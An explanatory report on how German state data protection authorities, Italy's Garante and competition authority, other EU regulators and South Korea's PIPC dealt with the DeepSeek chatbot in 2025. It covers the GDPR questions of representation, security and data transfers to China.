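# Baden-Württemberg's 2025 warning about DeepSeek and the action of European regulators

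## What DeepSeek collected and what European law required

In early 2025 Tobias Keber, data protection commissioner of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, warned about DeepSeek, an online chatbot from a Chinese company of the same name. Keber heads an independent authority in Stuttgart, the Baden-Württemberg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (LfDI, from its German name). On 14 February the LfDI and several other German state authorities opened a coordinated review of the companies behind the chatbot. Italy had already banned the service, and in June Berlin's commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The authorities all relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in dealing with a company that had no office in the EU.

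### The app and its privacy policy

Liang Wenfeng, head of the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025) announced R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers and that, according to the company, matched OpenAI's o1. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) dates the release to 27 January, but that was the day of the stock market fall, when the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its value. By 25 January people had downloaded the DeepSeek app 1.6 million times, and it ranked first in the iPhone app stores of six countries, including the US and the UK, according to *What is China's DeepSeek* (Rai and Purnell, 2025).

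The privacy policy in force that month, dated 5 December 2024, listed the data DeepSeek reserved the right to collect. The list included dates of birth, email addresses, phone numbers, passwords, text and audio prompts, uploaded files, and proof of identity from people who contacted the company, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data*. It also included chat histories, according to heise's *Data protection at DeepSeek*. DeepSeek collected the model, operating system, IP address, system language, crash reports and performance logs from the user's device. It stored all this data on servers in China.

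Much of that is ordinary for a chatbot, which needs to receive prompts to answer them. The location of the servers was less ordinary, as was the collection of "keystroke patterns or rhythms", listed in the passage on device data.

### The keystroke question

People differ in how long they hold a key down and how fast they move to the next one, and software can use these differences to recognise them. In a report by the news agency dpa, carried by stol.it, a spokeswoman for Germany's cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), said the app might be able to read what users type before they send it. She also said that someone could use AI to build profiles from typing patterns and identify the same person again. The BSI considered this worrying at least in security-critical settings. In the same report, Rüdiger Trost of the security firm WithSecure cautioned against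 using the term "keylogger", which means spy software that copies everything a person types on a device. He said that what someone enters into a chatbot is a different matter.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek ever collected keystroke data. On 9 February 2025 South Korea's National Intelligence Service said its technical check had found DeepSeek collecting keyboard patterns that can identify a user, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Kimchi Origin*. Five days later DeepSeek removed the clause on keystroke data from its policy. It then told South Korea's privacy regulator that it had never collected such data in any country and had added the clause too early, while still designing the service. The regulator's findings became public on 24 April, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports the denial.

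The two accounts conflict. They would be consistent if the intelligence service had relied on the policy, which still contained the clause in early February, but the service described its work as a technical verification. The only support for DeepSeek's denial is the company's own statement. Even if the denial is true, DeepSeek gave its users wrong information by announcing collection it did not carry out, and the GDPR has rules about that too.

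### What DeepSeek changed, and what it kept

The privacy policy revision of 14 February 2025 removed the reference to keystrokes and added a supplement for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, with a table that matched each purpose for processing data to a legal basis (DeepSeek, 2025). For training its models on what users type, DeepSeek relied mainly on "legitimate interests", one of the grounds on which the GDPR lets a company process data without consent. The servers stayed in China, and The Asia Business Daily noted in *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged* that users still had no way to opt out. On 17 March, during the Korean inquiry, DeepSeek introduced an opt-out from training.

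Christakis and Raj examined the version of 22 December 2025. By then DeepSeek had become more explicit about training on user data and on personal data from public online sources, and had named a representative in the EU. It did not clearly offer European users an opt-out from training beyond the general right to object, and it gave little detail about how it gathers material from the web.

In February 2025 DeepSeek wrote that the arrival of a user's data in China might be "a direct provision" by the user or a transfer by someone else. In its policy of 10 February 2026, DeepSeek (2026) says that it "directly" collects, processes and stores the data in China. This change matters legally because, if the user hands the data straight to DeepSeek, the company can argue that the GDPR's rules on transfers abroad do not apply.

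### The open database

In a blog post of 29 January 2025, which Fortune (2025) reported two days later, the cloud security firm Wiz said it had found a DeepSeek database that could be opened over the internet without a password. Its researchers had mapped about 30 publicly reachable DeepSeek subdomains and found the database through two open ports that are less commonly used. They could run any query on it from an ordinary browser. One table held more than a million log entries dating back to 6 January, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's own systems. Depending on how DeepSeek had configured the database, an attacker might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server. Wiz did not try this and reported the problem to DeepSeek.

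DeepSeek closed the security gap within an hour, according to Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak, cited by Basic Thinking (2025). He said the database had been so easy to find that his team doubted it was the first to find it. In March, Bavaria's data protection commissioner for public bodies (Der Bayerische Landesbeauftragte für den Datenschutz) described an incident with the same details in *KI ohne Grenzen* (2025), without naming the company. The commissioner said it remained unclear how long the data had been exposed and whether outsiders had accessed them.

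### One prompt from Stuttgart

Suppose a woman in Stuttgart photographs a letter from her doctor in early February 2025, uploads it to the DeepSeek app and asks what it means. Several GDPR rules apply as her data moves from her phone to the server in China.

The first is Article 3(2), which determines whether the GDPR applies to DeepSeek. It covers a company outside the EU, wherever its servers are, that processes data of people in the EU in connection with offering them goods or services. Lithuania's regulator, the SDPI, reminded residents of this rule when it advised caution with the app. DeepSeek told Italy's regulator that the GDPR did not apply to it. If the rule does apply, DeepSeek is the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data, and the remaining duties fall on it.

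Before the woman uploads anything, Articles 12 to 14 entitle her to clear information about who is collecting her data, why, on what legal basis and for how long. Article 13 covers data collected from her, and Article 14 covers data about her from other sources, such as web pages that DeepSeek uses for training. In January, DeepSeek's policy was available only in English. Italy's regulator also objected that DeepSeek had not given a legal basis for each use of data.

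Article 27 of the GDPR requires most non-EU companies subject to the regulation to appoint, in writing, a representative in the EU. This gives users who want their data deleted, and regulators with questions, someone to contact. DeepSeek had no representative in February 2025. On 28 May it told the Greek regulator that it had appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna. Failing to appoint a representative is a breach regardless of how the company handles data, and the German states examined this issue first in their review, as heise reported in *Data protection authorities initiate proceedings against DeepSeek*.

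Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, both when personal data is sent and when it is stored. The open database is the obvious evidence against DeepSeek here. Krebs on Security's *Experts Flag Security, Privacy Risks in DeepSeek AI App* (2025) also reported experts' findings that the app sent some user and device data without encryption and relied on encryption keys written into its code, where an attacker can extract them.

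The last set of rules, Chapter V, covers transfers to countries outside the EU. Under the Bavarian guidance, a company first checks whether the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, a finding that the country protects data about as well as the EU does. China has no such decision, so the company needs appropriate safeguards under Article 46, usually standard contract clauses. These safeguards count only if the people concerned have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. Without them, Article 49 allows narrow exceptions. Lawyers dispute whether the woman's upload is a transfer in this sense, since she sends the data to DeepSeek herself, but the duties under the other articles apply either way.

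How the law applies is clearer when someone uses the app at work. When a clerk in a public office pastes a resident's letter into it, the office is a controller and, under the Bavarian guidance, is exporting the resident's data to the provider, so Chapter V applies to the office. DeepSeek might be only the office's processor, a firm that handles data on someone else's instructions, but a processor that trains its own models on the data without such instructions becomes a controller for that use. The commissioner advised Bavarian public bodies not to work with non-EU providers that are opaque about how they process data.

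### Why Chinese law matters

Contract clauses bind the companies that sign them, not governments. China's intelligence law obliges citizens and organisations to cooperate with the security authorities. According to the dpa report, many China observers read the law's vague wording as giving the intelligence services access to all data stored in the country. DeepSeek reserved the right in its policy to share data with public authorities where it believed in good faith that this was necessary.

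The Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2025), Berlin's data protection commissioner, later built her case on this point. She argued that Chinese authorities have extensive access to data available to Chinese companies, and that in China DeepSeek's users lack the enforceable rights and effective remedies that the EU guarantees. Her objection does not require proof that an official in China has read anyone's chats. If the destination country's law prevents the recipient from keeping its contractual promises, the exporter must add safeguards that work despite that law. Encryption is of little use here because the prompt must be decrypted before the chatbot can answer it.

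American services raise a related problem, since the US Cloud Act requires American firms to give authorities access even to data they store abroad. But the EU has an adequacy decision for US companies that join the Data Privacy Framework, and it has no comparable decision for China.

### The app and the model are different things

DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, under the permissive MIT licence, so anyone may download and run them. It released six smaller models at the same time. Someone who runs one of these on her own computer, disconnected from the network, sends DeepSeek nothing. Another company can also host the model on its own servers. The user then has to trust that company, and DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover what it does with her prompts.

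Germany's federal and state authorities made the same distinction in a joint paper, *Empfehlungen zum Einsatz von KI-Anwendungen von Anbietern außerhalb der Europäischen Union*. They advised people who install a model to first make sure that no data can leak out, for instance by using a separate, secured environment. They advised people who use an online interface never to enter personal or confidential data unless they know of effective protection against misuse.

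An office that runs the model on its own premises is still solely responsible for data protection, including security under Article 32, and it should have assessed whether the developer trained the model lawfully. But most of the German complaint about DeepSeek concerned the hosted service, and blocking the app would not affect the downloaded model.

### Many authorities and no lead

A company with offices in several EU countries normally deals with one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so no authority took the lead and each was competent on its own territory. This explains the parallel proceedings better than DeepSeek's lack of an EU representative, the cause given in reporting that Christakis and Raj cite. A representative is a point of contact and does not count as an establishment, so Austria's regulator did not become the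 lead authority when DeepSeek appointed Prighter.

Germany further divides supervision between a federal commissioner, who mainly oversees federal bodies, and the states, which oversee most private companies and their own public offices. Every state has its own authority, and Bavaria has two, one for public bodies and one for the private sector. The LfDI was the responsible authority for the woman in Stuttgart. If she had lived in Mainz or Hanover, a different office would have been responsible, with the same powers under the same regulation.

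A data protection authority can demand information, order a company to stop processing data, and impose fines. The maximum fine for a missing representative or poor security is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both figures double for breaches of the information duties or the transfer rules. These powers are harder to use against a company in Hangzhou. A week after the coordinated review began, Lower Saxony's commissioner, the LfD Niedersachsen (2025), told the public that DeepSeek's cooperation was uncertain and that violations would in practice be very hard to stop or punish.

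## The Baden-Württemberg warning and the joint review by German states

The accessible record does not include the wording, date or audience of Keber's warning. His office, the LfDI, was one of the state authorities that opened proceedings against DeepSeek on 14 February 2025, and it worked closely with Berlin on the June notice to Apple and Google, according to the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025). The quotable criticism of DeepSeek from those weeks came from Keber's colleagues in Rhineland-Palatinate and Lower Saxony, and their words cannot be taken as his.

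### The position of Keber's office

Keber's general views on Chinese platforms and on AI are better documented. They appear in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024* (2025), the annual report he sent to the state parliament on 10 March 2025, which covers the year before DeepSeek's breakthrough. In the opening essay, he discussed how ministries and parliamentary groups were increasingly using TikTok, which belongs to the Chinese group ByteDance, to reach young people. He doubted that TikTok had a valid legal basis for processing data, met the GDPR's special rules for minors or gave users the required information. He also accepted that the state has to respond to disinformation where people encounter it, so his office offered public bodies advice and a checklist while continuing to point out the problems.

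He set a firmer limit for public offices, which may use AI only if there is a legal basis for the processing and no data go to outside providers for the providers' own use. DeepSeek trained its models on what users typed, so under this rule town hall staff in Baden-Württemberg could not paste residents' letters into the chatbot.

State officials could instead use F13, a text assistant developed by Baden-Württemberg that answers questions, summarises documents and drafts memos. It runs on infrastructure that the state alone controls, which the LfDI considered essential for keeping data away from third parties. F13 looks up its answers in a separate store of official documents, and its underlying models are not trained on the administration's personal data. If a resident asks for her data to be deleted, the office can remove them from the store without also having to remove them from a model.

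The office's next annual report, published by LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2026), opens with a review of 2025 that does not mention DeepSeek.

### From a meeting in Berlin to parallel proceedings

The German data protection authorities discussed DeepSeek at an interim conference in Berlin at the end of January 2025. According to heise, Rhineland-Palatinate and several other states wanted to plan the next steps together and would probably start by sending the company a questionnaire about its data processing. Italy's regulator had already asked DeepSeek similar questions.

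Dieter Kugelmann, the commissioner for Rhineland-Palatinate, was the most outspoken of the German regulators. He told the specialist news service Tagesspiegel Background that DeepSeek seemed to lack "just about everything" that data protection law requires. He knew of no European branch or representative, and Basic Thinking reported on 31 January that he considered the missing representative a breach in itself. He said this before any German proceedings had begun. His broad verdict was a first impression, but anyone could check the point about the representative in DeepSeek's privacy policy.

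Kugelmann's and Keber's offices, in Rhineland-Palatinate and Baden-Württemberg, already jointly chaired a working group on AI. The conference of federal and state data protection authorities had set it up in November 2024 to follow the technology and its regulation, recommend action and encourage supervision that fits the risk.

In February Kugelmann's office was preparing its own proceedings, and a spokeswoman expected several other authorities to act in parallel, which they did on 14 February. Alexander Roßnagel, the commissioner for Hesse, announced the coordinated review in a press release on 20 February. According to heise, eight state authorities took part, but its article names only seven: Rhineland-Palatinate, Baden-Württemberg, Thuringia, Saxony-Anhalt, Hesse, Bremen and Berlin. The list does not include Lower Saxony or the two most populous states, North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria.

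The review was much narrower than the questionnaire would have been. The authorities examined whether the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing, had appointed a representative in the EU. They did not yet look at what DeepSeek did with people's chats, whether it had a legal basis for training on them, or who in China could read them.

### Why the authorities began with the representative

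Kugelmann's spokeswoman gave the main reason in the dpa report *Enorme Sicherheitsbedenken gegen chinesische KI DeepSeek*, published by stol.it: an authority can impose a fine for the missing representative alone, so it would not have to show that anyone came to harm.

A regulator has to prove three things. First, the GDPR applies to the company. Second, the company falls outside the exemption in Article 27(2), which covers public bodies and companies that process data only occasionally, handle no sensitive data on a large scale and are unlikely to put anyone at risk. A company whose chatbot takes prompts from the public around the clock processes data more than occasionally. Third, the company has not appointed a representative in writing. Article 13 requires a company that has a representative to give the representative's contact details in its privacy information, so a regulator can check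 the privacy policy and, if it lists none, ask the company for the written appointment.

DeepSeek could defend itself only at the first step, with an argument it had already tried in Italy. To find a breach of Article 27, a German authority would have had to reject that argument, and it could then have used the same reasoning in any later case about training data or security.

A case about transfers to China would have been harder. The regulators' own definition of a transfer was one obstacle, and Keber's office had explained it in the annual report for 2024. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data protection authorities coordinate, had agreed on three conditions in early 2023:

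1. An exporter, which may be a controller or a processor, is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question.
2. The exporter discloses personal data to a separate controller, joint controller or processor, the importer.
3. The importer is in a country outside the EU, whether or not the GDPR applies to it.

The LfDI concluded that Chapter V does not apply to people who send their own data directly. It was discussing international data transfers in general and did not mention DeepSeek, but the woman in Stuttgart who uploads her doctor's letter seems to be in this position. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, an analysis from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), later raised the same doubt about European regulators' descriptions of DeepSeek's practice as a transfer.

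The definition leaves regulators another route, because the exporter can also be outside the EU. A transfer could then occur one step later, when the DeepSeek company that collects the prompt passes it to the other DeepSeek company or to a contractor. To prove this, a regulator would have to find out how those companies share data inside China, and DeepSeek would be the main source of that information.

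DeepSeek remains responsible for the risks in China even when users upload their data directly. The LfDI pointed out that when data leave the EU without a transfer in the legal sense, for instance within a single company, Articles 24 and 32 still require protection against the dangers in the destination country. The company has to examine that country's law much as it would for a transfer. The EDPB's expert reports on government access to data in several countries, including China, can help with this. But an authority would still have to analyze Chinese law and DeepSeek's security measures, whereas the regulator in Wiesbaden could establish that the representative was missing without such an analysis.

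The drawback of starting with Article 27 is that a company can fix the breach cheaply. It can sign a mandate with a firm that represents foreign companies for a fee, without changing what data it collects or where it stores the data. The authorities would gain a representative to contact, but DeepSeek would handle users' chats as before.

### Advice to users and employers

While the review was under way, Germany's federal and state data protection authorities also wrote joint advice for people and organisations using AI applications whose providers are outside the EU and have named no representative there. The advice does not name DeepSeek, but it links to notices about the app from other European regulators. It is undated, but one link is to a notice Luxembourg's authority published in February 2025.

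Besides warning about installing models and using online interfaces, the authorities recommended choosing a provider that is open about its data processing and documents how it complies with the GDPR. They also said that users who know of no effective safeguards against misuse should assume there are none. This rule is strict, but it is sensible for a service whose provider is hard for regulators to question.

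The authorities advised employers to make their staff aware of the risks, and reminded them that since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI Act had required organisations using AI to ensure that their staff understand it well enough. They also advised organisations to check whether the provider has a representative, because without one people may find it very difficult to enforce their rights.

A German employer or public office that enters customers' or residents' data into DeepSeek is itself a data controller and must answer to its state's commissioner. Regulators could therefore use such advice to limit some uses of the chatbot without cooperation from China. They had no such power over private individuals entering their own data, who could ignore the advice.

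Baden-Württemberg's contribution shows in the reading list at the end of the paper, which includes the LfDI's discussion paper on the legal grounds for using AI. The LfDI was the first German authority to open such a paper to public comment, in November 2023. In the second version, published in October 2024, it separated the stages of processing more clearly and rewrote the part on legitimate interests, the legal ground DeepSeek later cited for training on users' input.

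Some federal ministries already had rules that kept DeepSeek out, and these rules also applied to American chatbots. In principle, the interior ministry had banned external cloud services and the finance ministry had banned the official use of online text generators, according to the dpa report. DeepSeek was not on the economics ministry's list of permitted applications.

### Lower Saxony's separate warning

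Lower Saxony's commissioner, Denis Lehmkemper, issued a warning on 21 February, the day after the Hessian announcement. He said that Chinese companies offering apps in Europe must also handle Europeans' data lawfully, and that DeepSeek probably still had much to do to meet this requirement. His office, the LfD Niedersachsen, based this assessment on DeepSeek's privacy policy and on the access to data that Chinese law gives the country's security authorities.

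Lehmkemper's office was less careful on two other points. It presented DeepSeek R1 as a freely accessible model, then listed complaints that apply only to the hosted chatbot. It also assumed that DeepSeek was failing to comply with the AI Act but cited no provision in its press release. In February 2025, little of the Act applied beyond its bans on certain practices and the duty to train staff, so this charge was much weaker than the one about the missing representative.

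### The answer from Greece

The first known answer to the question the German states had asked in February came from a Greek case. The German regulators' joint advice had linked to the Greek data protection authority's announcement of its investigation. The authority issued an interim ruling on 21 May 2025, and on 28 May DeepSeek told the authority that it had appointed Prighter in Vienna.

The short interval suggests that the Greek ruling prompted the announcement, but pressure from Germany may also have contributed. By then the German states had been asking DeepSeek the same question for more than three months, and Berlin's commissioner was pressing it over transfers to China. This suggests that a company without an office in the EU may respond to one regulator when others have been asking for the same thing, and that all of them benefit. The representative in Austria is also the contact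 for users and authorities in Germany, so the woman in Stuttgart now had somewhere in the EU to send a deletion request.

The appointment ended the breach, but an authority could still have fined DeepSeek for the months in which it had served European users without a representative. Under Article 27(5), appointing a representative does not shield the company from legal action.

The German authorities also could not punish the representative in Vienna in DeepSeek's place. A representative has to pass on letters, hold the record of processing activities and provide information when a regulator demands it. The EDPB's guidelines on the GDPR's territorial scope limit the representative's own liability to duties of this kind. If DeepSeek ignored an order to stop processing, the authorities would still have to enforce it against a company in China.

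The larger objections remained. By the time Berlin notified Apple and Google a month later, the main German dispute with DeepSeek had shifted to the data going to China, which the February review had not addressed.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that a German authority has fined DeepSeek over the missing representative or formally closed the review. A fine would have punished a breach that DeepSeek had already remedied, and collecting it in China would have been difficult. Keber's office also had plenty of other work. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ständigen Ausschusses* (2025) reports that he told a state parliament committee on 4 December 2025 that he had about 75 staff for more than eleven million residents and 460,000 companies. His office had received 4,034 complaints in 2024, and he expected well over 5,000 in 2025, partly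 because people were using AI to write them. He also said he did not want the office to be known only for its fines.

The office may soon have far fewer staff for such cases. *Baden-Württemberg will massiv beim Datenschutz kürzen* (Scheibchen, 2026) reported that Keber protested in November 2026 against a plan to cut the office's posts by 40%. He said the cut would violate EU rules and take a chainsaw to the right to complain.

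## Italy's ban and the responses of other regulators

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, moved faster than its German counterparts. It questioned DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 and on 30 January banned the company from processing Italian users' data. The German authorities held their Berlin meeting on 29 January.

### From questions to a ban in two days

The Garante wrote to the DeepSeek companies in Hangzhou and Beijing to ask which personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they kept the data on servers in China. Its press release, *IA*, cited a possible high risk to the data of millions of people in Italy. According to Christakis and Raj, the Garante also asked what data DeepSeek used to train its models and whether it collected any by scraping websites.

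DeepSeek replied on 29 January that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante summarised this reply in its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), and reported its own checks. The app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, and the QR code on DeepSeek's website no longer led to it, but the website still worked. A notice there warned that new registrations might be slow because of "large-scale malicious attacks", and existing users could log in as usual.

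The Garante concluded that DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered its service to people in Italy, so the GDPR applied under Article 3(2)(a). "Unquestionably" is a strong word for the evidence in the order. According to Recital 23 of the GDPR, a website does not target people in the EU merely because they can open it. DeepSeek's terms were not available in Italian, and the company later told Italy's competition authority that it had not advertised in the country beyond posting news on X, Discord and LinkedIn. The app was the weak point in its defence, because Apple and Google let developers choose the countries in which they offer an app, and DeepSeek could hardly have withdrawn its app from the Italian stores without having offered it there.

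### What the Garante relied on

The Garante found breaches of these parts of the GDPR:

- Article 31, the duty to cooperate with the regulator, because DeepSeek's reply left the main questions about its data processing unanswered.
- Articles 12, 13 and 14, because the privacy policy was incomplete and available only in English.
- Article 6, because the policy did not give a legal basis for each use of data.
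- Chapter III, which covers users' rights, because people who lack this information cannot properly exercise them.
- Article 32, on security, because DeepSeek stored the data in China.
- Article 27, because DeepSeek had no EU representative.

The list does not include Chapter V, on transfers abroad. Christakis and Raj consider the Garante's use of Article 32 more precise than Berlin's later argument about transfers, because it avoids the dispute over whether a user's own upload is a transfer. But the Garante gave only one sentence to the security of storage in China and did not explain what made it insecure.

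The Garante based all these findings only on DeepSeek's privacy policy, the company's reply and a look at the app stores and the website. That can be enough for an urgent order, which is meant to stop a risk while the investigation continues. The regulator can lift the order if the company turns out to be right, but nobody can recall chats that have already reached a server in China. Imposing a fine takes more work because, under Article 83, the regulator has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company acted deliberately. The Garante opened that fuller investigation on the same day, after finding DeepSeek's reply "totally insufficient", according to Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

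The order is confusing about how long the ban would last. The Garante acted "as a matter of urgency" and reserved the right to take further measures, but it also declared the processing unlawful and imposed a "definitive" limitation, which in practice meant that the ban had no expiry date.

### How far the ban worked

DeepSeek had removed the app from the Italian stores before the Garante issued its order, so the questions of 28 January probably contributed more to the removal than the ban did. The order was supposed to deal with what remained, the website and the existing accounts. It bound only the two Chinese companies and did not require Italian internet providers to block the site. Ignoring it is a criminal offence under Italian law and can also lead to a GDPR fine, but there is no public sign that the Garante has pursued either penalty.

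DeepSeek's website apparently stayed open in Italy after the ban. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the ban, officials of Italy's competition authority (AGCM) asked the chatbot "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") and recorded its friendly answer. They also asked it to explain Pythagoras's theorem. The authority's decision (AGCM, 2025) includes these exchanges and states that people in Italy had been able to reach the web chat since November 2023.

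Christakis and Raj reported at the end of January 2026 that the ban was still in force. On 2 July 2026, the Garante mentioned the ban in the press summary of its annual report, *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), but did not say it had lifted it. The order has no expiry date, and as of early December 2026 there is no public sign of a withdrawal or a final decision, so it probably still stands. It did not, however, keep Italians from using the chatbot in a browser.

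In March 2023, the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT and gave its developer, OpenAI, twenty days to respond. OpenAI improved its privacy notices and let users opt out of having their data used for training, and the Garante lifted the ban within weeks. In December 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million for the earlier breaches, and OpenAI appealed. DeepSeek could also have made changes to get its ban lifted, but it would first have had to accept that European law applied.

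### The competition authority's agreement

The AGCM, which also protects consumers, opened a separate case on 2 April 2025. It objected that DeepSeek did not properly warn users about "hallucinations", false or invented statements in a chatbot's answers. The only warning was a short note, in English even when someone wrote in Italian, that the text was AI-generated and "for reference only".

DeepSeek did not respond to the AGCM's first letter, so the authority published the notice in its bulletin in June. In late August the company asked to see the case file, and in September it attended a hearing and offered changes through the Milan office of the law firm Fieldfisher. In its formal offer, *Formulario impegni* (2025), DeepSeek promised a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, another after answers on medical, legal or financial matters, and Italian terms of use for anyone with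 an Italian IP address. It also promised to train its staff in Italian consumer law and to reduce hallucinations.

The AGCM accepted the offer on 16 December 2025 and closed the case without finding an infringement. The promises became binding, with fines of €10,000 to €10 million if DeepSeek broke them. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reported that the Italian version of the website already carried a longer warning in early January. In the same report, Fang Liang of the consultancy Concordia AI said that changes to the interface and the terms are fairly easy, while technical improvements are harder to guarantee. The AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) announced the result on 30 April 2026, together with similar agreements with two other AI companies.

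Italian authorities had now taken incompatible positions, since one had forbidden DeepSeek to process Italian users' data and another had made it improve a service that cannot work without processing that data. The AGCM did not discuss the ban in its decision, but it noted that the Italian terms would be the first time DeepSeek had adapted its site to any country. This adaptation makes it much harder for the company to maintain that it does not serve the Italian market.

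A third Italian regulator, AGCOM, which supervises communications and enforces the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) in Italy, argued that the DSA covered DeepSeek because it worked as an AI search engine. The AGCM disagreed, because DeepSeek searches the web only when a user turns that function on, and not for every question even then. In response to "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?"), Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek gave a conversational reply. The classification affects enforcement because a non-EU company covered by the DSA must appoint a legal representative whom authorities can hold liable for its breaches, whereas a GDPR representative's liability is much narrower. AGCOM reserved the right to act.

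### Questions to the company

Ireland's Data Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek on 29 January 2025 to ask how it processed the data of people in Ireland. A year later, Christakis and Raj had found no public information about the outcome. France's authority, the CNIL, announced on 30 January that its AI department was analysing the chatbot and would question the company about how it worked and what risks it posed. Neither authority told users to avoid the service, as far as published accounts show.

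DeepSeek gave a substantial answer to the questions from France's CNIL, according to DSK's *Protokoll* (2025), the minutes of the German data protection authorities' conference on 26 and 27 March. It wrote about the company's responsibility for the data and did not claim that the GDPR's territorial rule excluded it. DeepSeek responded differently in Germany, where several state authorities had given it four weeks to name a representative. Only Keber's office in Baden-Württemberg had received a reply, in which DeepSeek said it needed no representative because its service was not aimed at the European market.

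Stuttgart had received a refusal about two months before DeepSeek told the Greek regulator that it had appointed one. The refusal was also hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's own privacy policy, which had included a section for European users since 14 February. The chair of the German conference suggested waiting for further replies and letting Rhineland-Palatinate coordinate any further joint steps.

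### Warnings to the public

On 3 February, Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, advised people not to install DeepSeek's model or its configuration files in their IT systems and never to enter personal or confidential data in the online version. It also advised employers to make their staff aware of the risks, and recommended choosing tools that comply with the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. It warned that users would find it "difficult, if not impossible" to exercise their rights without a DeepSeek representative in the EU.

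Aleid Wolfsen, chairman of the Dutch regulator, asked people to think twice before typing sensitive information into DeepSeek and drew attention to data about others. A user who uploads a document about someone else may send that person's data to China without that person knowing, and may be responsible for doing so. This concerns people at work more than private users, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal activities. The Dutch regulator also announced its own investigation.

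On 7 February, Poland's data protection authority, UODO, recommended "extreme caution" in *The Personal Data Protection Office recommends caution when using DeepSeek* (2025). It based this advice on DeepSeek's privacy policy and the Chinese government's powers to access data, and warned that a provider might use people's data for purposes those people had not intended, such as training or marketing. On 11 February, Lithuania's regulator, SDPI, urged residents not to use the app, or at least to think carefully before entering sensitive data about themselves or others.

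A regulator can issue such a warning within days and without the company's cooperation. But the warning protects only people who read and follow it, and it does nothing for someone whose data another user uploads.

### The European task force

The EDPB discussed DeepSeek at its plenary session on 11 February 2025 and widened the remit of its ChatGPT task force to cover enforcement against AI services more generally. It also called for a "quick response team" for urgent cases. It did not name DeepSeek in its announcement, but according to DSK, the task force was working on the company by late March.

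DeepSeek had no lead authority, so the regulators needed somewhere to share what they had learned. The task force's wider remit did not give it the power to ban or fine anyone. Italy's order had no effect in Austria or France. By early December 2026, the task force had published no finding on DeepSeek.

### South Korea

DeepSeek entered the South Korean market on 15 January 2025, and by the end of the month the country's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) was questioning it by email. The company admitted that it had not taken Korean law into account when it launched its service worldwide. On 15 February it removed its app from the Korean app stores at the PIPC's recommendation, but existing users kept their access, as in Italy. By the end of February DeepSeek had a representative in South Korea, about three months before it had one in the EU.

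The PIPC reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without disclosing it or obtaining users' consent. The data included the full text of prompts, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a company connected to ByteDance. DeepSeek said it needed this transfer for security and to improve the interface. The PIPC considered the transfer of the prompts unnecessary, and DeepSeek had stopped it on 10 April. The regulator also found that DeepSeek's terms excluded children under 14 but that nothing prevented them from signing up. DeepSeek added an age check during the inquiry.

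These findings are more specific than anything a European authority has published about DeepSeek. They also show who received the prompts after DeepSeek did, which matters for proving a transfer under the GDPR.

The PIPC told DeepSeek to delete the data it had already passed on, improve its security, keep a full privacy policy available in Korean and maintain a local presence. DeepSeek accepted, and on 28 April it restored downloads, about ten weeks after suspending them. It had to report on its compliance within 60 days, and the PIPC planned to inspect it at least twice a year. None of these steps required DeepSeek to move its servers out of China.

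### Why DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea

Christakis and Raj offer three explanations. The first is that the PIPC was a more credible threat because it had already ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, in a case involving the payment service Kakao Pay. Such an order would hurt an AI company more than losing free users in one country. But the PIPC would have had trouble enforcing one in Hangzhou too, and there is no direct evidence that the precedent influenced DeepSeek.

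They also point to a Korean rule, tightened in April 2025, that requires foreign companies with a local business unit to make that unit their representative. This explains little, because DeepSeek had already named its representative in February, and it told the AGCM that it had no offices outside China.

Their third explanation is that South Korea may have been a more valuable market than any single European country. This is possible, but they give no figures for DeepSeek's business there. They also allow that DeepSeek's response may have been less calculated, since the company reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when R1 came out and more than a dozen regulators approached it at once.

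The regulators' methods probably mattered as well. The PIPC negotiated for weeks, asked for changes DeepSeek could make and let the app return once it had made them, whereas the Garante banned the service after a single exchange of letters. Admitting that the law applied was also riskier in Europe, because DeepSeek could hardly accept that the GDPR applied in Italy and then deny it to the other authorities. The AGCM's case supports this explanation. DeepSeek ignored the AGCM's first letter, but once it was negotiating over a limited set of changes under Italian consumer law, it reached an agreement in about three months.

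## Berlin's request that Apple and Google block the app

Meike Kamp, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, first dealt with DeepSeek directly but, like the Garante, had no success. She then asked Apple and Google to block the app. Both companies have offices in the EU, and their app stores distribute DeepSeek in Germany.

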